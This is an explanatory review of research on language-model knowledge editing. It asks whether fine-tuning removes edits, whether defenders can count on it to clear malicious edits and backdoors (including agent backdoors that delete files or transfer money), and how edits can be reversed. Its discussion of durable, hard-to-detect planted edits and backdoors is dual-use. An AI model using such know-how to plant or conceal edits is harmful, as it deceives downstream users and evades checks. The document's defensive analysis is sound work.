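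Perpendicular shifts don't cancel each other. If editing moves a vector by (0, 1) and fine-tuning moves it by (3, 0), the total shift is (3, 1), which still contains the whole edit. To cancel the edit, fine-tuning would have to move the vector in the opposite direction. Unrelated directions are also nearly perpendicular when vectors have many dimensions. In Llama 2, whose vectors have 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.016 in absolute value. The measurement is therefore consistent with fine-tuning that shifts vectors in directions unrelated to the edit.

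Such training can still change the answer. Transformers rescale each vector before passing it to the next attention or MLP block, so a large perpendicular shift reduces the edit's share of the total. For example, rescaling (3, 1) to length 1 leaves only 0.32 in the edit's direction. The shift might also favour a third answer, which would fit the cases where London replaced Philadelphia and Intel replaced Apple.

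### Is it ordinary forgetting?

Neural networks often forget what they learned earlier when they are trained on something new, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Cheng and colleagues argue that this is unlikely to explain edit decay, because fine-tuned models did about as well on the commonsense tasks whether or not they had been edited first. After LoRA fine-tuning, for example, Llama 2 averaged 78.0% with 100 MEMIT edits and 79.9% with none.

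That comparison can't settle the matter, because both models had just learned the commonsense tasks. Forgetting would show up in things the training didn't cover, such as the edits themselves or the original facts that Wen and Zhang tracked. Unedited models lost roughly a fifth of those original facts when fine-tuned, so some forgetting clearly happens. It remains unclear why many edits are more vulnerable to it than ordinary facts.

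Wen and Zhang suggest that a model learns an ordinary fact from many differently worded passages, which spreads the fact over many layers, whereas an edit comes from a single wording and is stored in one or a few layers. In terms of the small example, an ordinary fact would be stored in several matrices under several keys, so losing one would matter less.

They also suggest that ROME ties an edit to the format of a short factual statement, which would explain why its edits lasted best when the fine-tuning data had that format. But edits made with MALMEN or by training a single layer survived least well when the model was fine-tuned on those same statements, so matching the format isn't a general way to protect an edit.

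### AlphaEdit and the null space

AlphaEdit's edits faded more than MEMIT's on average, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is because AlphaEdit restricts its changes to the null space. They argue that fine-tuning concentrates on directions to which the model's output is highly sensitive, so changes outside those directions would be unstable, and training would tend to shrink or rotate them.

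They measured the larger average loss, but not how the training updates lined up with AlphaEdit's directions in these models. The explanation is therefore a conjecture, and the algebra gives some reason to doubt it. For one token, the gradient of W is a column vector times the key written as a row. If the keys in the training data lie in the directions that AlphaEdit protects, gradient steps can't change W in the directions that hold the edit. In the projected example, the edited matrix has the rows (−0.75, 1, 0) and (1.25, 0, 1), with the whole edit in the first column. Training on the protected keys (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) changes only the other two columns. By this reasoning, AlphaEdit's changes should be safer from overwriting than MEMIT's.

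Real training doesn't strictly confine updates to the training keys. AdamW, the optimiser Cheng and colleagues used, scales each entry of the gradient separately, which lets some of the update go in other directions. LoRA's additions aren't confined to the training keys either, because its matrix A starts from random numbers. AdamW can also shrink every weight slightly at each step, but the effect is too small to matter here. Three passes over 170,000 examples in batches of 64 make about 8,000 steps. At the study's highest learning rate, 0.00005, and a typical decay setting of 0.01, the weights would shrink by about 0.4% in total. With LoRA, the original weights stay frozen and don't shrink.

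Key drift is another possible explanation. Suppose training moves the edited fact's key from (0.8, 0.6, 0) to (0.28, 0.96, 0). The projected matrix now gives (0.75, 0.35), so the model returns to the old answer. The matrix from the plain formula, with rows (−0.12, 0.16, 0) and (0.8, 0.6, 1), gives (0.12, 0.80). The edit survives because the plain formula also changed the output for the neighbouring key (0, 1, 0), the side effect that projection prevents. An edit that leaves the outputs for neighbouring keys unchanged is easier to lose when its own key moves towards them.

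Rewording a prompt also changes the key, so if this explanation is right, edits that handle rewording badly should fade faster. Some of the CounterFact results fit. With 100 edits in Llama 2, paraphrase success before fine-tuning was 77.5% for AlphaEdit and 98% for MEMIT. LoRA then cut AlphaEdit's edit success from 100% to 66%, but MEMIT's only from 100% to 94%. In GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit handled rewording better than MEMIT (98% against 86.5%) and lost less edit success (4 points against 14). With 10,000 edits in GPT-2 XL, however, AlphaEdit again had the higher paraphrase success but lost 39 points of edit success, while MEMIT lost 17. The zsRE results show no consistent pattern. Key drift may explain part of AlphaEdit's fragility, but establishing that would require measuring the keys.

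Edits made without null-space projection also decay. Fine-tuning with DoRA lowered MEND's edit success by 17 to 19 points in each of eight zsRE tests across four models. Such similar losses are odd given how much the models and batches vary in size, so the exact figures may be unreliable.

### When the weights stay but the behaviour goes

Fine-tuning can remove a modification's effect without overwriting much of the modification itself. *Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?*, a 2026 workshop paper, examined changes in general behaviour rather than edits to facts. Activation steering strengthens or removes a chosen direction in a model's internal vectors, and some forms can be built into the weights. The experiments covered five instruction-following models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One intervention suppressed a behaviour learned in training, and another made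 a feature of the models' writing style more pronounced. The models then underwent ordinary fine-tuning, either on example answers or with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The steered behaviour persisted when the training data didn't contradict it and weakened when it did. But training undid less than 2% of the weight modification in every condition, even where much of the original behaviour had returned. According to the paper, this suggests that the models developed alternative pathways that reduced the modification's effect.

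The result makes overwriting an unlikely cause in those cases, but the pathways are inferred from the mismatch between weights and behaviour. Changed inputs to the modified weights, or many small changes elsewhere, could produce the same mismatch. Small changes are plausible because fine-tuning normally uses small steps and can alter what a model does without changing any one matrix much.

A factual edit is a narrower change than steering, so the 2% figure may not apply to edits. If something similar does happen to edits, a model could stop giving an edited answer while its weights still contain nearly all of the edit, and a comparison of weights would wrongly suggest that the edit still worked.

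The content of the training data may also matter for factual edits, even when it doesn't contradict them. Cheng and colleagues repeated some of their tests with HotpotQA, a set of 97,900 questions that require combining several facts. Edit success was consistently lower than after training on the commonsense questions. The largest gap was 14.3 points, for GPT-J with 100 MEMIT edits from zsRE. Training on factual questions may change how a model recalls facts more than training on commonsense questions does, though Cheng and colleagues caution that their training settings might not have been the best for HotpotQA.

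### Keeping training away from a single edit

Freezing the edited layer would preserve an edit if fine-tuning disturbed it only by overwriting that layer. Wen and Zhang tried two versions of freezing on GPT-2 XL, with edits made either by ROME or by training a single layer. As in their other experiments, they stopped each run at a fixed target, so a model with few trainable layers had to train longer to reach it.

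In one experiment, the edit was made in layer 1 of a 48-layer model, and then only the layers after layer 10, 20, 30 or 40 were fine-tuned. More edits survived when fine-tuning started at a later layer. When only the layers after layer 40 were fine-tuned, edits survived about as often as the original facts.

Wen and Zhang present this as evidence for keeping training away from the edited layer, but it also points to rerouting. Even the run that started training after layer 10 did not change the edited matrix or any layer that produces its key, so neither overwriting nor key drift was possible. Yet fewer edits survived than in the runs that started at later layers, so the extra losses must have come from changes in the layers after the edit.

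In the other experiment, the edit was in layer 10, and only a window of five layers was trained, with its position varying between runs. The fewest edits survived when the window was centred on layer 10. More survived when it excluded that layer, and moving it farther away could help further. The window's position made little difference to the original facts, which fits the idea that ordinary knowledge is spread more widely. A window centred on layer 10 also includes the layers just before it, so the loss of edits may come from key drift as well as overwriting.

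The exact position of an edit within the early layers matters less. When Wen and Zhang placed edits from ROME and single-layer training at different layers before layer 10, a similar share survived instruction tuning. MALMEN, whose edits generally lasted best, changed late layers (43 to 48 in GPT-2 XL and 27 to 32 in Llama 3), while ROME changed layer 6 in both models. Late edits might be safer because few layers remain after them to bypass them. But MALMEN also computes its changes differently, and nobody has separated the effect of the method from that of the location.

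Freezing layers makes training take longer and leaves the model less capacity to learn new material. It also stops working if edits accumulate until they occupy every layer. Wen and Zhang present it as a way to preserve single edits, and all the models in these two experiments contained only one.

### Training only some layers of Llama 2

Cheng and colleagues tested a similar idea on models with many edits and reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They used AlphaEdit to insert 100 or 1,000 CounterFact edits into layers 4 to 8 of Llama 2's 32 layers, then fine-tuned all the layers, only the edited ones or only the others. They report that training only the edited layers removed the most edits and training all the layers removed the fewest. With 100 edits, edit success was 66% after training only the edited layers, 72% after training only the others and 98% after training all of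 them.

It would be strange if training more layers did less damage, and this result appears to come from a mistake in the comparison. The 98% listed for Llama 2 is GPT-2 XL's score after DoRA, and the paraphrase and neighbourhood scores also match GPT-2 XL's. Elsewhere in the same paper, Llama 2 scores 61% after DoRA and 66% after LoRA. With 1,000 edits, the comparison lists 90.55% for training all layers, which is again GPT-2 XL's score after DoRA. Llama 2's score is 56.90%.

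The error extends beyond the all-layer results. The scores listed for the unedited Llama 2 (20% edit success, 35% paraphrase success and 69% neighbourhood success) also come from GPT-2 XL, as do those listed for the edited model before fine-tuning. In the 100-edit case, the pre-fine-tuning scores come from a copy of GPT-2 XL that had already been fine-tuned with LoRA, which is why fine-tuning all layers appears to raise edit success from 96% to 98%.

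The scores for selective training seem to belong to Llama 2. Their neighbourhood success, between 79.5% and 83.6%, is close to Llama 2's in the main results, and the commonsense averages are far above anything GPT-2 XL achieved. The individual task scores that Cheng and colleagues quote for all-layer training match their DoRA results for Llama 2, so those are the natural replacement for the faulty comparison (all figures are percentages):

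| Edits and layers trained | Edit success | Paraphrase success | Commonsense average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 edits, before fine-tuning | 100.00 | 77.50 | 1.50 |
| 100 edits, all layers | 61.00 | 49.50 | 80.25 |
| 100 edits, edited layers only | 66.00 | 68.00 | 65.43 |
| 100 edits, other layers only | 72.00 | 64.00 | 80.61 |
| 1,000 edits, before fine-tuning | 99.10 | 67.80 | 3.28 |
| 1,000 edits, all layers | 56.90 | 42.85 | 79.98 |
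| 1,000 edits, edited layers only | 57.80 | 60.95 | 65.35 |
| 1,000 edits, other layers only | 60.30 | 54.40 | 72.46 |

With this correction, training all the layers removes the most edits, and the surprising part of the finding no longer holds. Some of the differences in edit success are too small to rely on. With 100 edits, a 5-point difference is five facts, and with 1,000 edits, the gap between training all layers and training only the edited ones is less than a point. Paraphrase success differs more clearly, and with 1,000 edits it was 18 points lower after training all layers than after training only the edited ones.

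In the corrected figures, training the whole model removed at least as many edits as training only the edited layers, and left the model about 15 points better on the commonsense tasks. These figures don't support Cheng and colleagues' recommendation to train only the edited layers to remove unwanted edits when other performance isn't a priority. Their summaries of the layer experiment also conflict. In the introduction they recommend updating the non-edited layers to preserve edits, in the results section they find no benefit in doing so, and in the conclusion they report that tuning the edited layers doesn't help remove covert edits.

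How much accuracy is lost by training only the edited layers is uncertain, because much of the measured loss comes from one benchmark, HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage. With 1,000 edits, HellaSwag accuracy was 32.1% after training only the edited layers and 89.0% after training all layers. The difference was much smaller on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, where accuracy was 68.1% and 71.4%. Without HellaSwag, the gap between the two averages shrinks from about 15 points to about 9. HellaSwag scores also varied widely when Cheng and colleagues trained every layer of Llama 2 with LoRA, from 90.3% without edits to 9.4% with 1,000 AlphaEdit edits. Some of the apparent loss may therefore reflect an unstable training run or problems in scoring the answers.

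The corrected results agree with Wen and Zhang that leaving the edited layers untrained helps preserve edits, but suggest that the benefit is much smaller. Compared with training every layer, it saved 11 of 100 edits, and with 1,000 edits it improved edit success by about 3 points. More than a quarter of the edits still failed in each case.

The two experiments protected different parts of the model. The "other" layers in Llama 2 include those before layer 4, which help produce the keys, and all those after layer 8, which can reroute the output. Wen and Zhang got their best result by freezing everything up to layer 40 in a model with one edit. This ruled out key drift and left only eight layers that could reroute the output. A closer test would freeze Llama 2 up to a late layer and train only the remaining layers, with hundreds of edits in place. It would also need to measure how well the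 model could still learn the new task.

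## Can fine-tuning be relied on to remove malicious edits?

In the layer experiments, the researchers knew where the edits were. A company that downloads a model with a hidden edit doesn't know where the edit is, or even that it exists, but will probably fine-tune the model anyway. *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (He, Liu et al., 2025) suggests that this fine-tuning could work as a defence. In its experiments, edits to image generators generally weakened after fine-tuning, even when the training had nothing to do with the edits.

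Fine-tuning has several advantages as a way to remove malicious edits. It requires no copy of the original model and no knowledge of an edit's content or which weights hold it. One run acts on every edit at once, and because most adopters fine-tune for their own reasons, any removal takes no extra work. Attackers may also favour a method whose edits fade easily. *Editing Large Language Models Poses Serious Safety Risks* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the position paper behind the garlic example, lists published demonstrations of malicious editing. ROME and the prompt-based IKE appear most often, and ROME's edits were the least likely to survive fine-tuning in Wen and Zhang's test on Llama 3.

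To rely on fine-tuning, though, a defender has to accept four claims:

1. Ordinary fine-tuning removes most edits.
2. Malicious edits fade as readily as the factual edits that researchers have tested.
3. A model that has lost its malicious edit is sound.
4. The defender can tell that the edit has gone.

The last claim matters because "most" means some edits remain. A defender who could see that an edit had survived could train again or try another method.

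### Ten planted edits

Suppose an attacker plants ten edits in a model and all ten work. The highest flip ratio that Cheng and colleagues list for GPT-J is 25.27%, or roughly one edit in four. At that rate, fine-tuning breaks 2.5 of the ten on average, and seven or eight remain. If each edit flips independently of the others, the chance that all ten go is

0.25¹⁰ ≈ 0.00000095

or about one in a million. The chance that all ten survive is 0.75¹⁰, about 6%.

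The true rate in that run may be higher, since edit success fell by 44%. A 44% rate would leave five or six of the ten edits, and the chance of removing all ten would be about 1 in 3,700. Even at the rate for ROME in Llama 3, where about 63% of the edits failed, three or four would remain and the chance would be about 1 in 100. Fine-tuning would have to erase each edit with a probability of 93% to have an even chance of removing all ten, and 99.5% to have a 95% chance.

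The ten edits are probably not erased independently, because they all go through the same training run. Edits made together using MEMIT or AlphaEdit also share the same few matrices, and a change in the earlier layers can shift all their keys. A harsh run may therefore erase most of the edits, and a gentle run almost none. Suppose each edit has a 45% chance of being erased in half of all runs and a 5% chance in the other half. The average is still 25%, but the chance of losing all ten rises to about 1 in 5,900.

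In the extreme case, where the ten edits always survive or fail together, the chance that fine-tuning removes all of them is 25%. No kind of dependence can raise it above that, because removing all ten requires removing each one, and each is removed only 25% of the time. An attacker may need only one edit to survive, and at this flip ratio at least one does in at least three runs out of four.

Ordinary fine-tuning removes most edits in some combinations of model, editing method and training, but not in many others. In the zsRE results, the average relative fall in edit success was below 40% for each kind of fine-tuning.

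### Edits built to last

Those experiments used standard editing methods, which are designed to make an edit work immediately, not to make it survive further training, so any edit that lasted did so by accident. Someone planting a malicious edit has a reason to make it last, can expect the next user to fine-tune the model, and can test the edit's durability before releasing the model.

Both the position paper and a later survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), report that some backdoors placed by editing still worked after fine-tuning. Both rely on the same original study, so they count as one piece of evidence. The models in that study ranged from GPT-2 XL to a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

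The finding may not carry over to newer models. Li and colleagues tried the same technique on three models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and measured attack success, which is how often a model does what the attacker wants when the input contains the attacker's signal. Attack success ranged from 0% to 40% across two tasks per model and was below 2% in three of the six cases. The test may partly explain the low rates, since one model scored only 50% on a task with two possible answers, no better than guessing. Li and colleagues didn't fine-tune these models after planting the backdoors, so the results don't show whether a working backdoor in a newer model would survive fine-tuning.

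Fine-tuning can also trigger the harm. Li and colleagues describe planted behaviour that stays dormant in the released model until a user fine-tunes it in an ordinary way. Researchers have demonstrated this only in models with up to 3 billion parameters, and attack success dropped significantly when the user's task conflicted with the planted behaviour.

### What clean training does to backdoors

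Several defence studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how well backdoors withstand fine-tuning on clean data. Most of these backdoors came from training on poisoned examples, not from model editing, so the results show what planted behaviour can withstand but not how often a malicious edit would survive.

*Malice in Agentland* (2025) tests the setup closest to routine fine-tuning. A user takes a backdoored base model for agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using software tools, and fine-tunes it on 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 clean examples. In a separate test on web-browsing tasks, the user fine-tunes on data from the same source that the attacker had poisoned, with every malicious example removed, which is the best data a defender could hope for. Li and colleagues ran a similar test on RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model. They took backdoored copies and trained LoRA or another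 kind of adapter on clean sentiment or news data.

Also, *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes backdoors that respond to a particular person's voice, and *BadToken* (2025) describes backdoors in models that take both images and text.

| Study | Backdoored model | Clean fine-tuning | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Malice in Agentland* | Agent using software tools | 1,000 to 5,000 examples | above 90% |
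| *Malice in Agentland* | Agent browsing the web | the attacker's source, cleaned | 100% |
| Li and colleagues | RoBERTa, eight combinations | LoRA or another adapter | 99.7% to 100% |
| *You Are the Trigger* | Whisper-medium, a speech model | three sets of speech data | 0% to 2.3% |
| *You Are the Trigger* | Multimodal system using Qwen2.5-3B | speech data | 32.5%, down from 46.5% |
| *BadToken* | Image-and-text model, token-addition backdoor | 500 examples | 0% |
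| *BadToken* | Image-and-text model, token-substitution backdoor | 500 or 2,000 examples | 98% or 87% |

Fine-tuning removed some malicious edits completely and others not at all. The clearest example is in *BadToken*, where fine-tuning on 500 clean examples eliminated one of two backdoors and left the other almost untouched. A defender who doesn't know which kind of backdoor a model contains can't predict whether fine-tuning will remove it.

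The test set-up can matter just as much. *TARE* (2026), a study of how to evaluate backdoor defences, applied a standard benchmark's fine-tuning defence to two sets of backdoors. Attack success afterwards averaged 1.5% on the benchmark's backdoors and 36.9% on those the researchers installed. They also found a flaw in their own tests: the defender's clean data hadn't been independent of the attacker's choice of data to poison. Correcting it reduced the number of successes from 47 to 37 out of 48 in the main image-classification tests. The amount of clean data determined the outcome, so a high removal rate from a laboratory with plenty of it may not apply to a company with a few hundred examples.

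### Training designed to clean a model

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested a method for removing backdoors that the defender knows nothing about. The defender installs a second, known backdoor, then trains the model to behave normally when that backdoor's trigger appears, hoping this also removes the hidden one. The tests used Qwen3-8B as an agent whose hidden backdoors could make it delete files or transfer money.

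Across 115 experiments, installing the known backdoor alone erased the hidden one about 56% of the time. About 15% of the hidden backdoors persisted fully and 10% persisted in part. The remaining 19% were rerouted, so the attacker's signal still worked but triggered the action the defender had planted. Unlearning the known backdoor removed most of the hidden backdoors that remained, and the hidden backdoor's attack success rate ended below 5% in 35 of 40 runs.

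The method of unlearning made some difference. The hidden backdoor fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs when the model learned to continue the user's task, and in 14 of 18 when it learned to announce the known signal and decline the harmful action. This is a good result for a defender who knows nothing about the hidden backdoor, but unlearning still failed in one run out of eight overall. The result also comes from one model in one test environment, and the training was very different from ordinary fine-tuning on customer-service transcripts.

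Huang and colleagues also planted two to four hidden backdoors in the same model. Installing a known backdoor then erased only about 36% of them, so the odds of removing one planted behaviour can depend on what else the model contains. This is another reason to distrust the one-in-a-million figure. Still, the same treatment could erase one backdoor in a model and leave another working. When the defender then unlearned the known backdoor, 19 of 21 results for the hidden ones fell below 5%.

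A simpler method did much worse. Li and colleagues gave five models a backdoor that makes them comply with harmful requests, then trained each model on 50 examples of refusing them. Attack success fell from 56% to 6% in one model, an instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B, but rose by 2 to 8 percentage points in the other four. With only 50 test requests, rises that small could be chance, but the backdoor clearly survived in all four.

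### What remains after an edit disappears

If fine-tuning stops a model from recommending garlic water for COVID-19, the model might recommend another useless remedy instead, much as "Intel" replaced "Apple".

A malicious edit can also do damage beyond the planted statement. Youssef and colleagues cite experiments in which inserting one gender-biased sentence into Llama 3 increased its bias in most other categories, such as race and religion. In others they cite, inserting a single unethical response made models more likely to respond unethically on unrelated topics. These wider effects might remain after fine-tuning removes the edit itself, but the studies of edit decay didn't measure them.

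Some of the mechanism behind a malicious behaviour may remain after the behaviour has gone. After successfully cleaning a model, Huang and colleagues examined it with a technique that shows which words each layer is pushing the model towards. The model responded normally to the attacker's signal, but words connected with the backdoor were still among the ten strongest candidates at some middle layers. This is an illustration from one model and doesn't establish that the backdoor could return, but it does mean that normal output is weak evidence that a model has lost all trace of an attack.

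Fine-tuning to remove a malicious edit can also make a model less safe. In Li and colleagues' tests, the 3-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.2 complied with 10% of harmful requests that didn't contain the attacker's signal before the training on refusals, and with all of them afterwards. Li and colleagues also cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on apparently harmless instructions weakened a model's safety training. But in their own test, training on 5,000 ordinary instructions raised one model's refusal rate from 82% to 95% and lowered another's only from 100% to 99%.

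### Testing for an unknown edit

Someone who knows what an edit says can check whether fine-tuning removed it by asking the model about it before and after. A tester without that knowledge has to guess what to ask. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives an example of how hard this is for a backdoor. The phrase that activates the backdoor is four tokens long and the model's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, so there are 49,152⁴, or about 6 billion billion, sequences of that length. Testing on normal questions doesn't help, because the model's accuracy is about 88% with or without the backdoor.

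A false fact is easier to find because anyone who asks about garlic and COVID-19 will see the planted answer, without using a secret phrase. But someone has to think to ask, and a test of the company's own task probably won't include the question.

General ability tests are unlikely to reveal malicious edits either. In *EditRisk-Bench*, Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) made malicious edits to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. After editing with ROME, the models gave the planted answer to 87–99% of questions, up from 21–24%. Mao and colleagues report that the models largely kept their general abilities, which makes the edits difficult to detect.

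In their results, ROME's edits left only 41% to 50% of unrelated answers unchanged, a measure called locality. These side effects could be a warning sign, but a defender needs the original model to notice them, and fine-tuning was attractive partly because it doesn't need that model. Fine-tuning also changes answers, so a comparison made afterwards can't easily separate its effects from those of the edit.

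Fine-tuning can remove a malicious edit that the defender knows nothing about, but the defender then can't confirm that the edit is gone. A defender who knows what the edit says can test for it, and can also use methods that target it directly.

### Who is exposed

How much this matters depends on how likely a downloaded model is to contain a malicious edit. Youssef and colleagues base their argument on how easily someone could make such an edit and on research demonstrations, not on known attacks. Free software libraries with example code let people with limited programming skills edit models, and each edit takes few resources. Editing is also precise. In GPT-2 XL, ROME succeeded on 99.8% of the prompts used for editing and 88.1% of reworded ones.

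Their other main concern is how people share models. Anyone can modify a model and upload it to a platform such as Hugging Face, sometimes under a name close to the original's. The uploader might say they fine-tuned it to summarise news articles, and nobody checks that this is the only change. The model may indeed be better at summarising, which makes users less likely to suspect a hidden edit. Users who come across a planted falsehood may also take it for an ordinary AI mistake.

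Youssef and colleagues answer three objections:

- **Editing ruins models.** Some single ROME edits have made a model collapse, and long sequences of edits can make it unusable. They reply that improved versions of ROME avoid many of these failures and that other kinds of editing seem to be free of them. An attacker may also need only a few edits. But the locality scores in *EditRisk-Bench* suggest that side effects are still considerable.
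- **Most people use proprietary models.** The companies behind those models control the weights. Youssef and colleagues point out that journalists and organisations with privacy concerns often prefer models they can run themselves, and that an employee could edit a proprietary model from the inside. The objection does limit how many people use a vulnerable model directly, though it says little about how many read what such models write.
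- **The risks aren't new.** Unedited models already produce biased and false statements. Youssef and colleagues reply that an edit can be more targeted, and that many detection methods look for systematic patterns, which a few edits may not produce. This is persuasive for a single planted claim, which would barely affect an average score.

They also rate vulnerability as low for people who fine-tune models, medium for people who use models directly, and high for people who only encounter the output. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements. The low rating for fine-tuners is based on their technical skill and their use of trustworthy models, not on an assumption that their training removes edits.

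Fine-tuning does not protect people who use a model as shipped, because any malicious edit remains at full strength. *You Are the Trigger* likewise reports that its attack on Whisper threatens only models deployed as shipped. Fine-tuning therefore gives the most protection to fine-tuners, whom Youssef and colleagues already consider less vulnerable. Fine-tuners also pass models on, and if an edit survives their training, their users receive it from a source they may have more reason to trust.

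### Routine fine-tuning and deliberate cleaning

A company that fine-tunes a model for its own purposes can reasonably expect some hidden edits to have weakened. It can't tell how many, because that depends on the model, the editing method, the training data and the edits themselves. Routine fine-tuning therefore doesn't justify accepting a model from an unknown source or skipping a test the company would otherwise run.

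Fine-tuning chosen as a cleaning step can justify more confidence if its effect is measured. A defender could plant harmless test edits in a copy of the model, apply the planned training and count how many remain. If none of 30 test edits survives, the true survival rate is probably below 10%, because at that rate the chance of losing all 30 would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 test edits, with none surviving. These calculations again assume that edits survive independently of each other, so spreading the test edits over several training runs would be better than putting them all in one.

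The estimate would apply only to edits like the ones in the test, and an attacker's might be more durable. Harsher training might remove more malicious edits, but it can also erase beneficial ones and damage the rest of the model, as full fine-tuning appears to have done to Llama 2. If a trusted source offers the same base model, downloading and fine-tuning that copy is safer than trying to clean a suspect one.

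## Removing an edit directly

Reversal tries to restore an edited model's original answer by targeting the edit directly, whereas fine-tuning weakens an edit as a side effect of teaching the model something else. Reversal suits a defender who can't get a trusted copy of the original model, or who wants to keep something in the edited one, such as a useful correction.

Suppose a model contains both the garlic claim and the chancellor update, and the defender wants to remove only the garlic claim. After reversal, the model should no longer recommend garlic water, should return to its original answer about treating COVID-19, and should still name Friedrich Merz as chancellor. An operation can achieve one of these aims and fail at the others. For example, setting the whole edited matrix to zero would probably stop the planted answer, but it would also destroy any other edit stored there.

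A defender who has the original weights can simply copy the old matrix back. The harder problem is to reverse an edit without them.

### Dropping the strongest components

Youssef and colleagues, in the study that supplied the chancellor example, start from the idea that an edit has to be strong. To override the old answer reliably, it has to stand out from everything else in the matrix. Singular value decomposition separates the strong parts of a matrix from the weak ones by writing it as a sum of rank-one components:

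W′ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Each component of the singular value decomposition is a unit column vector times a unit row vector, scaled by its singular value σ. The components are ordered from strongest (largest σ) to weakest. A ROME edit is itself rank-one, so a strong edit may appear almost unchanged as the first component. The method, called bottom-rank approximation, subtracts the few strongest components and puts what remains back into the model.

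For example, an original matrix might have the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0.5). The key (1, 1) gives (1, 0.5), so the model gives the first answer. An edit adds 2.5 to the bottom-right entry, so the same key gives (1, 3) and the model gives the second answer. ROME's full formula can make a change like this because its covariance matrix lets the row of the edit differ from the key. The edited matrix has singular values of 3 and 1. Dropping the stronger component leaves the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), so the key gives (1, 0) and the model returns to the first answer.

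The original matrix's 0.5 is also gone, so another key, (0, 1), which used to give (0, 0.5), now gives (0, 0). Real matrices may also contain ordinary components stronger than the edit. If this matrix had a third row and column whose only nonzero entry was 5, the defender would have to drop two components to remove the edit.

In GPT-2 XL, the strongest component of the edited matrix was almost parallel to the edit, with a cosine of 0.98. In GPT-J the cosine was 0.77, and in Llama 3 no single component exceeded 0.37 on average, so there the defender has to drop several. Youssef and colleagues tested the method on 310 CounterFact edits, each made by ROME in a separate copy of the model (all figures are percentages):

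| Model | Planted answer after dropping 1 | Original answer after dropping 1 | Planted answer after dropping 15 | Original answer after dropping 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 7.42 | 87.10 | 0.97 | 93.87 |
| GPT-J | 60.65 | 32.26 | 2.26 | 78.71 |
| Llama 3 | 95.48 | 5.48 | 6.45 | 80.00 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) | 62.90 | 31.94 | 24.52 | 62.58 |

The best restoration at any setting was 94.5% for GPT-2 XL, 80% for GPT-J and Llama 3, and 62.9% for Qwen2.5. These figures come from choosing the number of components to drop after seeing the results, but a defender who always dropped 15 would have lost at most 1.3 percentage points.

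Reversing an edit removes the planted answer more often than it restores the original one. About 19% of the cleaned GPT-J models gave neither answer. In one Llama 3 example, the original model gave Canada as the singer Doug Paisley's country of citizenship, and the edit changed it to Belgium. After reversal, the model gave the United States. Similar failures are more common when fine-tuning erases an edit.

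The score checks only whether the next token matches the original model's, so it is too strict in some cases and too lenient in others. One cleaned model generated "footballer" for David Beckham where the original generated "soccer player", which counts as a failure. Another generated "the age of 88" for when the writer Concha Espina died, where the original generated "the age of 70", which counts as a success because both begin with "the".

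Youssef and colleagues found that reversal also brought the models' full probability distributions closer to those of the original models. The KL divergence from the originals, which is zero when two distributions are identical, fell from 11.6 to 0.2 for GPT-J and from 9.0 to 1.5 for Qwen2.5. With 15 components removed, Llama 3 did about as well on six language tests as it had just after editing.

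### Other editing methods and larger batches

MEMIT and AlphaEdit change several matrices, so Youssef and colleagues dropped the same number of components from each. The table shows the best restoration they found, with the number of dropped components in brackets. A dash means they didn't report that combination.

| Method and model | One edit | 1,000 edits at once | 1,000 edits in batches of 100 |
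|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | – | – | 81% (750) |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | – | 59% (105) | 59% (125) |
| MEMIT, Mistral 7B | 75% (54) | 67% (490) | – |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 | 55% (33) | 47% (1,065) | 49% (565) |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL | 81% (475) | 81% (550) | 81% (465) |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 | 64% (2,162) | 63% (1,065) | 62% (1,165) |

Making 1,000 edits instead of one lowered restoration by about 8 points for MEMIT and hardly at all for AlphaEdit. But reversing AlphaEdit requires removing far more components. Youssef and colleagues attribute this to the null-space projection, which makes an edit less prominent among the strongest components. A matrix in Llama 3 has at most 4,096 components, so removing 2,162 discards more than half of them in every edited layer. The six language tests covered only the removal of 15 components from a single matrix, so they don't measure how the larger removal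 affects the rest of the model.

A defender removing a MEND edit could easily drop the wrong number of components. Dropping one restored 74% of the original answers in GPT-2 XL and 71% in GPT-J, and almost eliminated the planted answers. Dropping a second cut restoration to 56% and 11%, respectively. The planted answers stayed at zero, so a defender who tested only for those would have missed the fall in restoration.

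Without the original model, the defender can't measure restoration directly. Harmless test edits that resemble the attacker's could again help, this time to choose the number of components. The defender also has to know which matrix to treat. The weights can contain clues to this, and sometimes to the edit's content.

### One mask for many edits

Bottom-rank approximation handles each edited matrix separately. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) instead looked for a set of weights that many different edits depend on. They trained a mask, a grid of ones and zeros the same size as the edited matrix. Multiplying the matrix by the mask entry by entry keeps the weights matched with a one and sets the others to zero.

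For ROME, they trained one mask on 3,000 CounterFact edits, each in its own copy of the matrix. Training favoured a mask that did three things:

- made the original answer more probable than the planted one;
- set no more than about a tenth of the weights to zero;
- kept the model's output close to that of the unedited model.

For MEMIT, they made 1,000 edits at once and masked only the last of the edited layers. They then applied each mask to edits that had played no part in its training:

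| Method and model | Weights set to zero in the masked layer | Original answer more probable than planted one | Top answer matches original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
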